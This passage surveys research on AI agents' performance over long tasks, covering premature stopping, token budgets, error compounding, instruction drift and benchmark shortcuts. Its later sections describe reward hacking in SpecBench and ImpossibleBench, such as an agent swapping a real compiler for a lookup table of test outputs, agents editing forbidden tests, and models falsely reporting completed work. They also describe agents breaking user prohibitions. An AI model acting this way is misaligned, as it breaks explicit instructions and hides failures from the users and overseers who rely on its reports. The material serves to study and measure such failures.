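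Li and colleagues found 124 failed runs in which the agent stopped by itself. Partial credit is a rough measure of how much the agent had done by then. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, averaged 0.11 in these runs, so it was stopping with most of the work undone. Kimi K2.7 Code averaged 0.51, the highest of any model.

In 14 of the 124 runs, the agent had already scored at least 0.75. Seven models stopped on the same legal task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Li and colleagues call these "false finishes" and blame weak checking. That is probably fair, but the legal task may also have given the models little sign that anything was wrong, since all seven stopped at nearly the same score. In many of the benchmark's tasks, the checks an agent can see cover only simple cases, and hidden tests decide most of the score. An agent that misses a hidden fault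 has misjudged its work, but the agent that stopped after 11 of 81 pages had a list of the other 70, so better checking of the finished pages would not have been enough.

Agents also don't seem to choose a particularly good time to stop. *Long-Horizon Scaling* reports that on AutoLab, the last submission before an agent stopped was its best so far only 26% of the time, compared with 47% for its other submissions. On FrontierSWE, the figures were 30% and 44%. Agents tended to stop after submitting work, whether or not it was an improvement.

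The agent that works longest is not necessarily the best. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) covers tasks in which an obstacle permanently blocks the agent. For each run, the researchers identify the step at which the agent has seen enough evidence of the obstacle, then check whether it stops before that step, within ten steps after it, or later. Some models often continued to the 80-step limit, which is usually a fault in these tasks. SkillHorizon contains only tasks that a program has already completed, so it can't show whether Grok 4.6, its most successful model, would recognise an impossible task and stop.

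### Letting agents choose when to stop

In September 2025, *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported that some models submitted their answers too early and others too late, which made the scores hard to compare. The benchmark asks agents to discover hidden rules by experiment. In one task, the agent enters two five-letter sequences, sees what five unknown rules turn them into, and repeats this until it can describe the rules.

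Luo and colleagues therefore ran two versions of the test. In the "fixed" version, agents had to run 50 experiments before answering in two of the tasks, and 25 in a genetics simulation. In the "free" version, they could answer whenever they liked. Comparing the two gives some idea of how much a model's own stopping decision affects its score, which a single test with one limit can't do.

When they could choose when to stop, all five models made fewer tool calls on the letter sequences, with averages falling from between 54 and 99 to between 18 and 25. Stopping earlier lowered Qwen3-235B's score by 6.44 points. But it did not hurt DeepSeek-V3 in the genetics simulation, because the model had been doing badly with the extra experiments. Its tool calls fell from about 71 to 12, and its score rose slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 4 points in each of the other two tasks when it could choose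 when to stop.

More steps didn't reliably help either. Luo and colleagues tested another model, GLM-4.5, with limits from 25 to 150 steps. On a puzzle about symbols in a grid, its average score peaked at 7.30 out of 100 with 125 steps and fell to 6.56 with 150. In the genetics simulation, it did best with 25, the lowest limit tested. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are out of date, but the method is still useful because counting tool calls alone would have made DeepSeek-V3's short runs look like a serious failure.

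### How a small budget can look like inability

An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a model can't do a task when it only ran out of token budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mainly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured how much the budget affects results. They tested three generations each of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and GPT (5, 5.2 and 5.4). All six models had the same harness, prompts and token budgets, and ran at a high effort setting.

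Each attempt had a budget of 5 million to 30 million tokens, much larger than usual. The researchers recorded how many tokens each model had used when it first reached its best answer. From this they could work out what its score would have been with any smaller budget.

On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, raising the token budget from the usual 1 million to 10 million increased the average score by 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge in many subjects, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points. Evaluators using the usual budgets would have recorded those extra correct answers as failures.

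Scores on other benchmarks barely changed. On SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of real software engineering problems, scores rose by only 0.3 points when the budget increased from about 16 million tokens to 30 million. But 16 million was already at the high end of normal practice, since published tests on this benchmark limit agents to between 50 and 250 turns, which McFadyen and colleagues estimate is equivalent to between 473,000 and 16 million tokens. Two evaluators could therefore report SWE-Bench Pro scores for the same model after giving it budgets that differed more than thirtyfold.

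Evaluators often don't report which budget they used. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of benchmark results, including developers' announcements and public leaderboards. They did not find a stated token budget in 69%, a stated time limit in 77% or a stated turn limit in 93%.

Scoring only the first answer can also be misleading. In this study, submitting an answer didn't end a model's run. Instead, the harness prompted the model to refine its answer or try a different approach. In one version of the test, the harness reported only that the answer had been saved, not whether it was correct. Even then, the share of SWE-Bench Pro problems with at least one correct submission was 12.7 percentage points higher than the share solved at the first attempt. On TerminalBench, a set of shorter command-line tasks, the gain was 8.4 points.

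These gains are somewhat inflated because the scoring gave credit for any correct submission, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, models kept their correct answers once they found them. Many ordinary harnesses accept the first final answer, so those problems would look beyond the model's ability, even though a single request to reconsider might have been enough to solve some of them.

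The benefit of extra budget was still limited. When models received no feedback, 92% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model had submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row, and only 8% because it ran out of tokens. Some of those repeated answers were right, but in the other cases the model apparently had nothing new to try, even with plenty of budget left.

### Which studies compare generations

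McFadyen and colleagues offer the best comparison of successive model generations among these studies. On most of the benchmarks, newer models solved more tasks and did so more consistently. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models generally stopped improving at smaller budgets than their successors did, so a tight limit would have hidden part of the progress between generations. That finding rests on only twelve problems. Because the harness didn't let models stop on their own, the study measures what each generation can do when made to continue, not whether Opus 4.6 gives up less readily than Opus 4.5.

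SkillHorizon and UltraHorizon each tested five contemporary models from different developers. Neither tested a model alongside its predecessor, so they cannot show whether any developer's models have become more persistent.

Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench tests successive versions of several models and records early exits. Newer versions did not consistently pass more tasks. Grok went from passing no tasks in version 4.20 to 13 in version 4.5, but GPT-5.3 Codex passed two tasks and the later GPT-5.4 passed one. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both passed seven. GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, passed two in version 5.1 and one in version 5.2. Each model attempted each task once, so a difference of one task could easily be chance.

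The clearest change in stopping is between Kimi K2.6, which gave up at an average score of 0.11, and Kimi K2.7 Code, which gave up at 0.51. The newer version may be less likely to abandon its work. But K2.7 Code is also a specialised coding model, and a model that gets more done per minute will have a higher score whenever it stops, even if it is no more likely to keep going.

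## Experiments on following instructions as tasks get longer

An agent can attempt every step of a long task and still fail, because one uncorrected mistake may spoil the result. GPT-5.6 Sol failed SkillHorizon's longest finance tasks in this way, although it completed most of the work. In controlled experiments, researchers can lengthen a task while keeping each step equally easy to measure how mistakes accumulate. They can also check whether an instruction given at the start of a session still affects what the agent does much later.

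### How small errors compound

Suppose an agent carries out each step correctly with probability p, and one error ruins the task. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting n steps right is pⁿ. To find the length of task that the agent completes half the time, set pⁿ equal to 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides. This gives n ln p = ln 0.5, so:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

The table shows the result for four levels of accuracy. The last column applies each level to the job described earlier, which involves 40 code files and 120 tool calls.

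| Step accuracy | Steps completed half the time | Chance of completing 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 14 | 0.2% |
| 99% | about 69 | 30% |
| 99.5% | about 138 | 55% |
| 99.9% | about 693 | 89% |

When accuracy is already high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can manage. But halving it from 1% to 0.5% would raise the score on a test of single steps by only half a percentage point. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is. For the same reason, two generations of a model might score almost the same on short tasks and very differently on long ones.

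The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Real agents break all of these assumptions. For example, an agent that runs the tests after each edit can catch some of its errors. If it makes a mistake in 1% of steps but repairs nine of every ten, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the task length it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Good checks can therefore help as much as switching to a model that makes a tenth as many errors.

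Errors also tend to come in groups. An agent that misunderstands time zones may convert six files wrongly for the same reason. If errors cluster in a few runs, more runs will be error-free than the formula predicts from average accuracy. If the error rate rises during the task, fewer will be. The formula also assumes that the agent attempts every step, so it does not account for an agent wrongly deciding to stop.

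### When the plan is already supplied

A model may fail a long task because it chose a bad plan, lacked necessary knowledge, or made a mistake while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that tests only the last of these. They supplied the knowledge as a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. They supplied the plan as a sequence of words from the list. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, and added it to a running total.

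The main experiment tested seven open models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, which answered without writing out any reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had an error-free total less than half the time. By the formula, that means an average accuracy of about 95% per turn or less, so accuracy must have fallen after the first turn. Larger models lasted longer, although they had no advantage in knowledge or planning.

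Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy fell because the conversation had become too long or because the model's earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. They rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Length had almost no effect on the accuracy of models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but their accuracy fell too when the history contained more errors.

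They call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another one. Asking models to check their own answers didn't completely fix the problem. Removing earlier turns from the conversation reduced it.

Reasoning seemed to remove self-conditioning. Versions of Qwen3 that reason in writing before each answer were as accurate on turn 100 when the whole history was wrong as when it was right. Their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, and their training may also have favored correct results over likely continuations. Most current agents reason in a similar way, so self-conditioning may affect them less than the models in the main experiment. However, adding numbers for 100 turns is very unlike repairing software for a day, and Sinha and colleagues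 also report self-conditioning in agents on more realistic tests, including online shopping.

In another experiment, models received many words at once and had to return the total in a single answer. A model's score was the largest number of words for which it was right at least 80% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. Without written reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could handle no more than six. Developers have replaced all of these models since September 2025, so the scores don't show which developer's models are most accurate now. The size of the gaps is still informative because all four leading models could add two numbers, so a short test would have shown little difference between them.

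An agent with tools would avoid most of these errors by writing a short program to do the sum. The task also can't show whether a model would give up, because the researchers prompted the model at every turn in the main experiment.

### Longer tasks or longer conversations

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested whether agents' performance declines because of the number of steps or the amount of text they have to read. The study covers 10,664 runs by nine models, ranging from Llama 3.2, with about a billion parameters, to DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion. The three commercial models are GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Because many of the models are old or small, the results provide little evidence of how reliable a leading agent was when the study appeared in September 2026.

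In three of the four kinds of task, the agent is given a sequence of operations, such as payments between accounts. In the fourth, the agent follows a hidden chain by using a tool to inspect each link, which reveals the next. Seven of the nine models completed every chain of two links, but no model completed more than a third of the chains with 16 links.

Llama 3.2 failed at every length, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite completed only 20% of the shortest chains, so Mittal overstates the decline by saying that every model collapsed from near-perfect success. The results are also erratic. Qwen2.5-7B completed 7% of chains with four links but 33% of chains with 16, the best result of any model at that length. All the success rates for this task are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each model had only about 15 attempts at each length.

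The compounding formula fitted better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success stayed high up to a certain length and then dropped suddenly. GPT-4o mini, for instance, completed every chain of four links but only 20% of those with eight. Accuracy also fell during a run, from 58% of steps in the first third to 44% in the last third. This might mean that the agents were getting worse, as in self-conditioning. But in a series of payments, one wrong balance can make later balances wrong even if the agent handles the rest of the payments correctly. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by judging each addition separately from the total it started with.

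To compare the effects of more steps and more text, Mittal presented the same operations in different ways. Some agents saw the full conversation, with one operation per turn. Others had the same number of turns but saw a shortened history and a record of the current state. As the task grew longer, their success fell faster than with the full conversation, but it would have fallen more slowly if too much text were the main problem. A third group received all the operations in one message. These agents had lower success at the start, but it declined at about the same rate as with the full conversation.

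This appears to contradict Sinha and colleagues, who found that removing earlier turns helped. The effect probably depends on what the harness removes. A list of wrong totals is harmful and unnecessary, whereas an agent tracking several accounts may rely on its previous working. An agent builder can't tell whether shortening the history will help without knowing what the agent still needs from it.

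In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), which Mittal cites, Laban and colleagues did find that conversation itself hurts performance, with large drops when models worked over several turns rather than one. They studied conversation with a user, not tool use, so the two results could both be right.

Mittal's predictions for real work are less convincing. Mittal reports an average step accuracy of 0.61 and predicts 42% success on tasks of eight steps and 24% on tasks of 100. But 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%, and over 100 steps the chance would be practically zero. The predictions don't follow from the formula and the reported average, though they may come from averaging over models and tasks that differ widely in accuracy.

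### Instructions that disappear and instructions that agents ignore

An agent may break an early instruction because it can no longer see it. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) deliberately creates this situation. A user planning a trip states five requirements in the first few turns of a conversation and later asks the agent to list them. By then the requirements are out of view, because the harness shows the model only the last four messages. Without help, any agent scores zero out of five, so the score reflects this limit rather than the model's own forgetting. The experiment then adds a tool for saving and retrieving notes to test how many requirements the agent can recover.

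*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) classifies a failure as a "memory limitation" when information has dropped out of the context window, and as "catastrophic forgetting" when the instruction is still in the window but the agent acts against it. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells the agent never to touch the part of a database that handles payments. Later, during a clean-up, the agent proposes deleting an index on the payments tables.

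The HORIZON benchmark appeared in April 2026 and covers web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. A task's length is defined as the smallest number of actions that would complete it, so repeating a failed action 50 times does not make a short task long. The researchers lengthen tasks either by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks. The published performance curves compare GPT-5 mini with Claude Sonnet 4.

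Success held steady or fell slowly at first as tasks got longer, then dropped sharply over a small increase in length. The drop came very early in web tasks and later in database and operating-system tasks. In these three areas, the gap between the two models narrowed once both were failing most of the time. Comparing models on tasks that are too long could therefore miss a real difference between them, as could comparing them on very short tasks.

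Wang and colleagues used a language model to find the causes of failure in over 3,100 runs. Memory limitation, catastrophic forgetting and false assumptions together caused 27.5% of failures. The other 72.5% came from mistakes in carrying out the work, including bad plans, misunderstood instructions, unnoticed changes in the environment and early errors that spread. Ignoring a visible instruction therefore caused only a minority of failures. They conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, but these percentages combine tasks of different lengths.

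The classification is also uncertain. When two experts labelled the same 40 failed runs, their agreement score was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model's agreement score with one human annotator was 0.84. A single run can have several faults, so identifying the main cause of failure is partly a matter of judgement. None of the seven categories is early stopping, so HORIZON can't show how often it happened.

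Wang and colleagues also describe a case from a study of OpenClaw, an agent that manages email. At the start of a session, it was instructed never to answer requests from outside the organisation. After hundreds of turns of routine internal messages, it replied to a polite outside enquiry, even though the instruction was still in its context window. This is a clear example of instruction drift, but a single incident can't show how often drift happens, and the polite wording may have mattered as much as the length of the session.

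Agents can also break an instruction as soon as they receive it. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), a simulated user gives the agent a fact it will need in a later session but tells it not to act on that fact yet. In early runs, some agents processed refunds straight away, so the work was already done when the later session began. *When Does Memory Help?* then changed its scoring to give no credit for work completed early. Across the full experiment of 9,940 sessions, 22 of the later tests began with the work already complete. That count would miss forbidden actions that did not complete the later task, but it suggests that the problem was uncommon.

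The agent had only just read the prohibition when it issued these refunds, so memory had little to do with them. A test that checks compliance only at the end of a session would not distinguish these refunds from drift. To measure drift, researchers need to check compliance with the same instruction at several points and compare the early results with the later ones.

### SlopCodeBench and requirements that accumulate

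Software projects often add requirements over time, and programmers have to meet the new ones without breaking the old ones. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent first writes a program that searches Python files. It then adds support for two more programming languages, a new kind of search, automatic corrections, and finally three further languages. At each stage the agent must extend its own earlier code, so a poor early decision makes later stages harder.

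Each stage begins a new conversation. The agent receives the new requirements and its existing code, but not the earlier conversation. Hidden tests check the new features and repeat all the checks from earlier stages. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can write code that continues to meet earlier instructions, not whether it remembers them.

No model completed all the stages of any problem. The table gives results for successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI, each run in its developer's own harness. "All tests" is the share of stages in which the code passed every test, including those from earlier stages. "New tests" leaves out the tests from earlier stages. "Erosion" is the share of the code's complexity in very complex functions, so lower is better.

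| Model | All tests | New tests | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 17.3% | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 21.9% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 |

The three versions of Opus hardly differ on the strictest measure. The gap between 9.7% and 8.2% is three stages out of 196, which could easily be chance. OpenAI's models improved more, most clearly in the structure of their code. The table shows each model's best run, and the harnesses differ, which may explain part of the gap between the two companies.

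Code quality usually declined as the problems went on. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the 473 human-written projects that Orlanski and colleagues examined. Agents passed the tests of core features in 64.6% of stages at the start but only 35.5% at the end. Later stages may be harder, but a crowded context window cannot explain the decline, because each stage starts with an empty one.

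When agents were told to avoid repetitive and overcomplicated code, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages in which it passed all tests also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. In most cases, the code started out better but then got worse at about the same rate as without the instruction. GPT-5.4 was an exception, and its code improved from start to finish.

There is little evidence on newer models. Tabbit's *SlopCodeBench* (2026) reports results on six problems with 30 stages in total, where GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable each passed all tests in 10 stages (33%). Each model had one run, and Tabbit labels the result unverified because it could not recheck the original source. Both models scored higher than the 14.8% GPT-5.5 got on a larger set of problems, but the smaller set may have been easier.

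### What METR's time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how models perform on longer tasks. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled people to attempt it. Each model makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

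The tasks mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person at least eight hours. With so few long tasks, estimates for the best models are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, partly because the times a person would need for many of the longest tasks are guesses.

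GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon depends on how cheating is counted, such as when the model extracts hidden code that contains the answer. METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures reliable.

METR published the latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update puts the horizon of recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a human working week. Faisal also reports that the horizon of the best models is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, and that METR has added much longer tasks to its set.

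People who need a dependable agent may care more about the length of task it completes 80% of the time. METR's May 2026 report put this at about 1.5 hours for the best public models, compared with 12 hours for 50% success, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The 50% horizon is thus eight times the 80% horizon. If accuracy were constant, as in the compounding formula, it would be only about three times as long (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1). One likely reason for the difference is that tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

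Horizons on ordinary work may also be much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the projections from the models' general capability scores, so they are not METR's own measurements. METR also expects shorter horizons on work that is less clearly defined than its tasks.

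METR explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model might finish a task that takes a person 12 hours in an hour or two, so a 12-hour time horizon doesn't mean that it can work alone for 12 hours.

METR also deliberately excludes the kind of work in which early stopping is easiest to see. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up. By that reasoning, converting 40 similar code files is a short task, however many tool calls it takes. A typical long task for METR is repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals another fault. An agent could do such repairs very well and still abandon a repetitive job. GPT-5.6 Sol often gave up on SkillHorizon's longest tasks, even though it had a horizon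 of at least several hours under METR's strictest scoring.

An agent that gives up on a METR task fails it, so stopping early can lower a model's time horizon. But the horizon alone doesn't show whether an agent that failed gave up, made a mistake or ran out of time. If landing Cursor's simulated rocket had been a METR task, the Opus model that spent hours failing at it would have received the same score as an agent that quit after two minutes.

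## Tests for shortcuts and false reports of completion

An agent that gives up on one of METR's tasks receives a failing score, but an agent that takes a shortcut may pass, because a grader often checks only part of what the user wanted. To catch shortcuts, researchers can hide some of the checks from the agent or set a task that no agent could pass honestly.

When an agent's work passes the tests but is wrong, as with the time zones in the 40 code files, the cause may be reward hacking (it rewrote the tests), low effort (it didn't read the code) or honest error (it misunderstood the new function). All three can look the same to the user, but reward hacking calls for a check that the agent can't alter, low effort for a higher effort setting, and honest error perhaps for a better model.

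### Hidden tests in SpecBench

Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench used hidden tests to score agents, and *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used them to measure shortcuts. In *SpecBench*, agents had to build 30 programs, from a reader for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines).

The agent receives a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. The hidden tests check the same features in combination. For a database program, the visible tests check separately whether it can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups. A hidden test might ask for all of this in one query. The specification already requires such combinations, and a reference program passes both sets of tests, so an agent that built what the specification describes should pass both too.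 The measure is a subtraction:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

A program that passes 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones has a gap of 65 percentage points. A small gap isn't always a good sign, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so those scores were almost no help in telling which programs worked. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had a gap of roughly 43 to 48 points. Less capable models generally had larger gaps. Harnesses may account for part of the difference, because the open models all ran in OpenCode, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's models ran in their developers' own harnesses.

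The gap also grew with the size of the program. The largest gap was 21 points among programs with reference versions under 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those over 25,000. Size is only a rough guide, since some small programs had large gaps for their length. Agents had just 10 minutes for each step, or 20 for compilers, which may have been too little for the largest programs.

### What produces the gap

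One task is to write a compiler for C, which is a program that turns C code into a program a computer can run. In one run, Codex fed the visible test programs to GCC, a standard compiler already on the machine, and saved the results. Its own "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of those results. It recognised each test program, looked up the saved output, and produced a program that printed it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

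The software around the model contributed to this. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. But a search program called AIDE kept a different version because that one scored highest on the visible tests. A developer who judged the two versions only by the visible tests would have made the same choice.

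Zhao and colleagues found few exploits this deliberate. More often, agents wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces did not work together. In the database task, for example, the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that the code for joining tables had produced. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

The size of the gap doesn't show whether an agent like this was careless or unable to do better, but a further experiment gives some indication. When the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents could apparently do the work when the visible tests covered it. (The task has only 11 hidden tests, so 9 points is about one test.) On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points with the extra tests, and on several other tasks it barely changed. In those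 cases, the work may have been too hard for the agents.

Some gaps between visible and hidden test scores have nothing to do with cheating. Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and without SpecBench's tests. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled valid programs well but also accepted invalid ones, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The tests used during its development contained only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but it looks more like an oversight that the human supervisors also missed.

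### Longer runs can lead to more shortcuts

In an earlier experiment, Zhao and colleagues had three models spend 100 steps trying to improve existing code. In 43 tasks, the code ran on graphics processors (GPUs), and the visible score measured how fast one piece of code ran by itself, while the hidden score measured whether a whole training job ran faster. Ten other tasks were problems such as scheduling and packing, with a few visible cases and a larger hidden set. The table gives the share of attempts in which the visible score improved but the hidden one did not.

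| Model | GPU code | Scheduling, packing and similar |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |

Opus 4.5 had the highest rate on GPU code and the lowest on the scheduling and packing problems, while GPT-5.1-Codex had the reverse. The order on scheduling and packing could be chance, since there were only ten of those problems. Either way, one column alone is a poor basis for calling one model more honest than another.

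The label "reward hacking" is also applied too broadly here, because an honest programmer might get the same result. If a piece of code takes up 2% of a training job, doubling its speed shortens the job by only 1%, which could easily be lost in measurement noise.

The change over time is more informative because the scoring stayed the same. The share of GPU tasks with a visible improvement was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real one after 10 steps, and 57.8 points higher after 100. Agents seem to have made most of their real improvements early and then continued to raise the visible score. Similarly, extra steps in SpecBench did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. An agent that never stops early may therefore produce worse work than one that does, if the only thing it can improve is a flawed score.

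Asking models to review their own work for signs of reward hacking had mixed effects. When the researchers triggered a review after every improvement in the visible score, the rate of hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on GPU code but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on the scheduling and packing problems.

### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) leaves little doubt about whether an agent took a shortcut or simply made a mistake. It takes problems from two existing coding benchmarks and alters the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might imply that the right answer is 2 while the altered test requires 3. In another version, the tests contradict each other, requiring both 2 and 3 for the same input. The agent is told to follow the written instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test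 is wrong. An agent that passes must have disobeyed these orders, so the ideal score is 0%.

On 349 realistic software tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54% by cheating, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. All three ran at medium effort or with a similar limit on reasoning. GPT-4.1 cheated so rarely that the researchers had only 13 examples to classify. Among Anthropic's models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7, whereas OpenAI's models improved less from one version to the next. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the rates don't describe current ones.

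Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests, although the instructions forbade it. OpenAI's models used more varied methods. In one task, a test required a value to equal two different pieces of text, so GPT-5 created an object that counts as equal to any text.

Some of these cases don't fit well with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's description of reward hacking, quoted by Nolan, as a kind of "laziness" in which a model takes the path of least resistance. Inventing an object that equals everything takes more work than writing one sentence to say that the test is wrong. Models also cheated more often on the impossible versions of easy problems than on those of hard ones, and one would expect the opposite if they cheated because the work was too demanding.

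More capable models generally cheated more in this study but had smaller gaps in SpecBench. The results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Most of SpecBench's gap comes from programs whose parts are badly connected, and more capable models connect them better. Passing an impossible test without editing it requires an ingenious trick, which more capable models are more likely to find.

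The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often models cheated on a set of shorter, self-contained problems. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under looser instructions and 1% when told to stop and explain any flawed test. The same instruction lowered o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. Strict wording helped much less on the realistic software tasks, where GPT-5's rate was 66% with looser wording and 54% with the strict version. A cheating rate therefore depends on the instructions and the kind of task, and a developer could make the same model look honest or dishonest by choosing them.

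The researchers also asked other models to read the records and identify the cheating. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 caught 86% to 89% of it on the short problems, but on the realistic tasks Opus 4 caught only 57% to 65% and Sonnet 4 only 42% to 50%. In one case that Opus 4 missed, the task was to stop using outdated option names, but the altered test required the outdated value. The agent, running Opus 4.1, wrote code that passed the test and justified this as keeping the software compatible with older versions. Zhong and colleagues can't tell whether it invented an excuse or misunderstood the task, so even this design does not always separate reward hacking from honest error.

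### When "this cannot be done" is the right ending

If the instructions and the tests contradict each other, an agent can't satisfy both. It helps most by following the instructions as far as possible, identifying the faulty test and leaving the decision to the user. That isn't early stopping, because more work wouldn't have finished the job. Reporting that all tests pass would do more harm, because it would hide the faulty test from the user, who could correct it.

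Yet the main version of ImpossibleBench gave agents no way to end a run like this. They had instructions to stop, but the harness ran for a fixed number of turns and returned an error after every failed submission. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by submitting a request for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. For the OpenAI models, much of the cheating apparently depended on a harness that could not accept an honest answer. An ordinary harness that keeps sending an agent back until the tests pass could create the same problem.

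An agent that did nothing or declared every task impossible would get a perfect score on ImpossibleBench, so the benchmark alone can't detect low effort. Zhong and colleagues therefore also gave agents the original, solvable problems. The option to ask for help only slightly lowered the agents' success on these.

Models also make false completion reports outside the laboratory. According to Nolan, OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that Codex sometimes claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, such as changing code that did not exist.

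### Epoch AI's grading of real work

Automatic tests work best when a program either runs correctly or doesn't, but much office work has no such test. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and its staff grade the results by the standard they would apply to a colleague.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October 2026 round, with an average of 65% of what the graders looked for. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work, so that score is not close to a pass. The missing parts may also be the hardest. For instance, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

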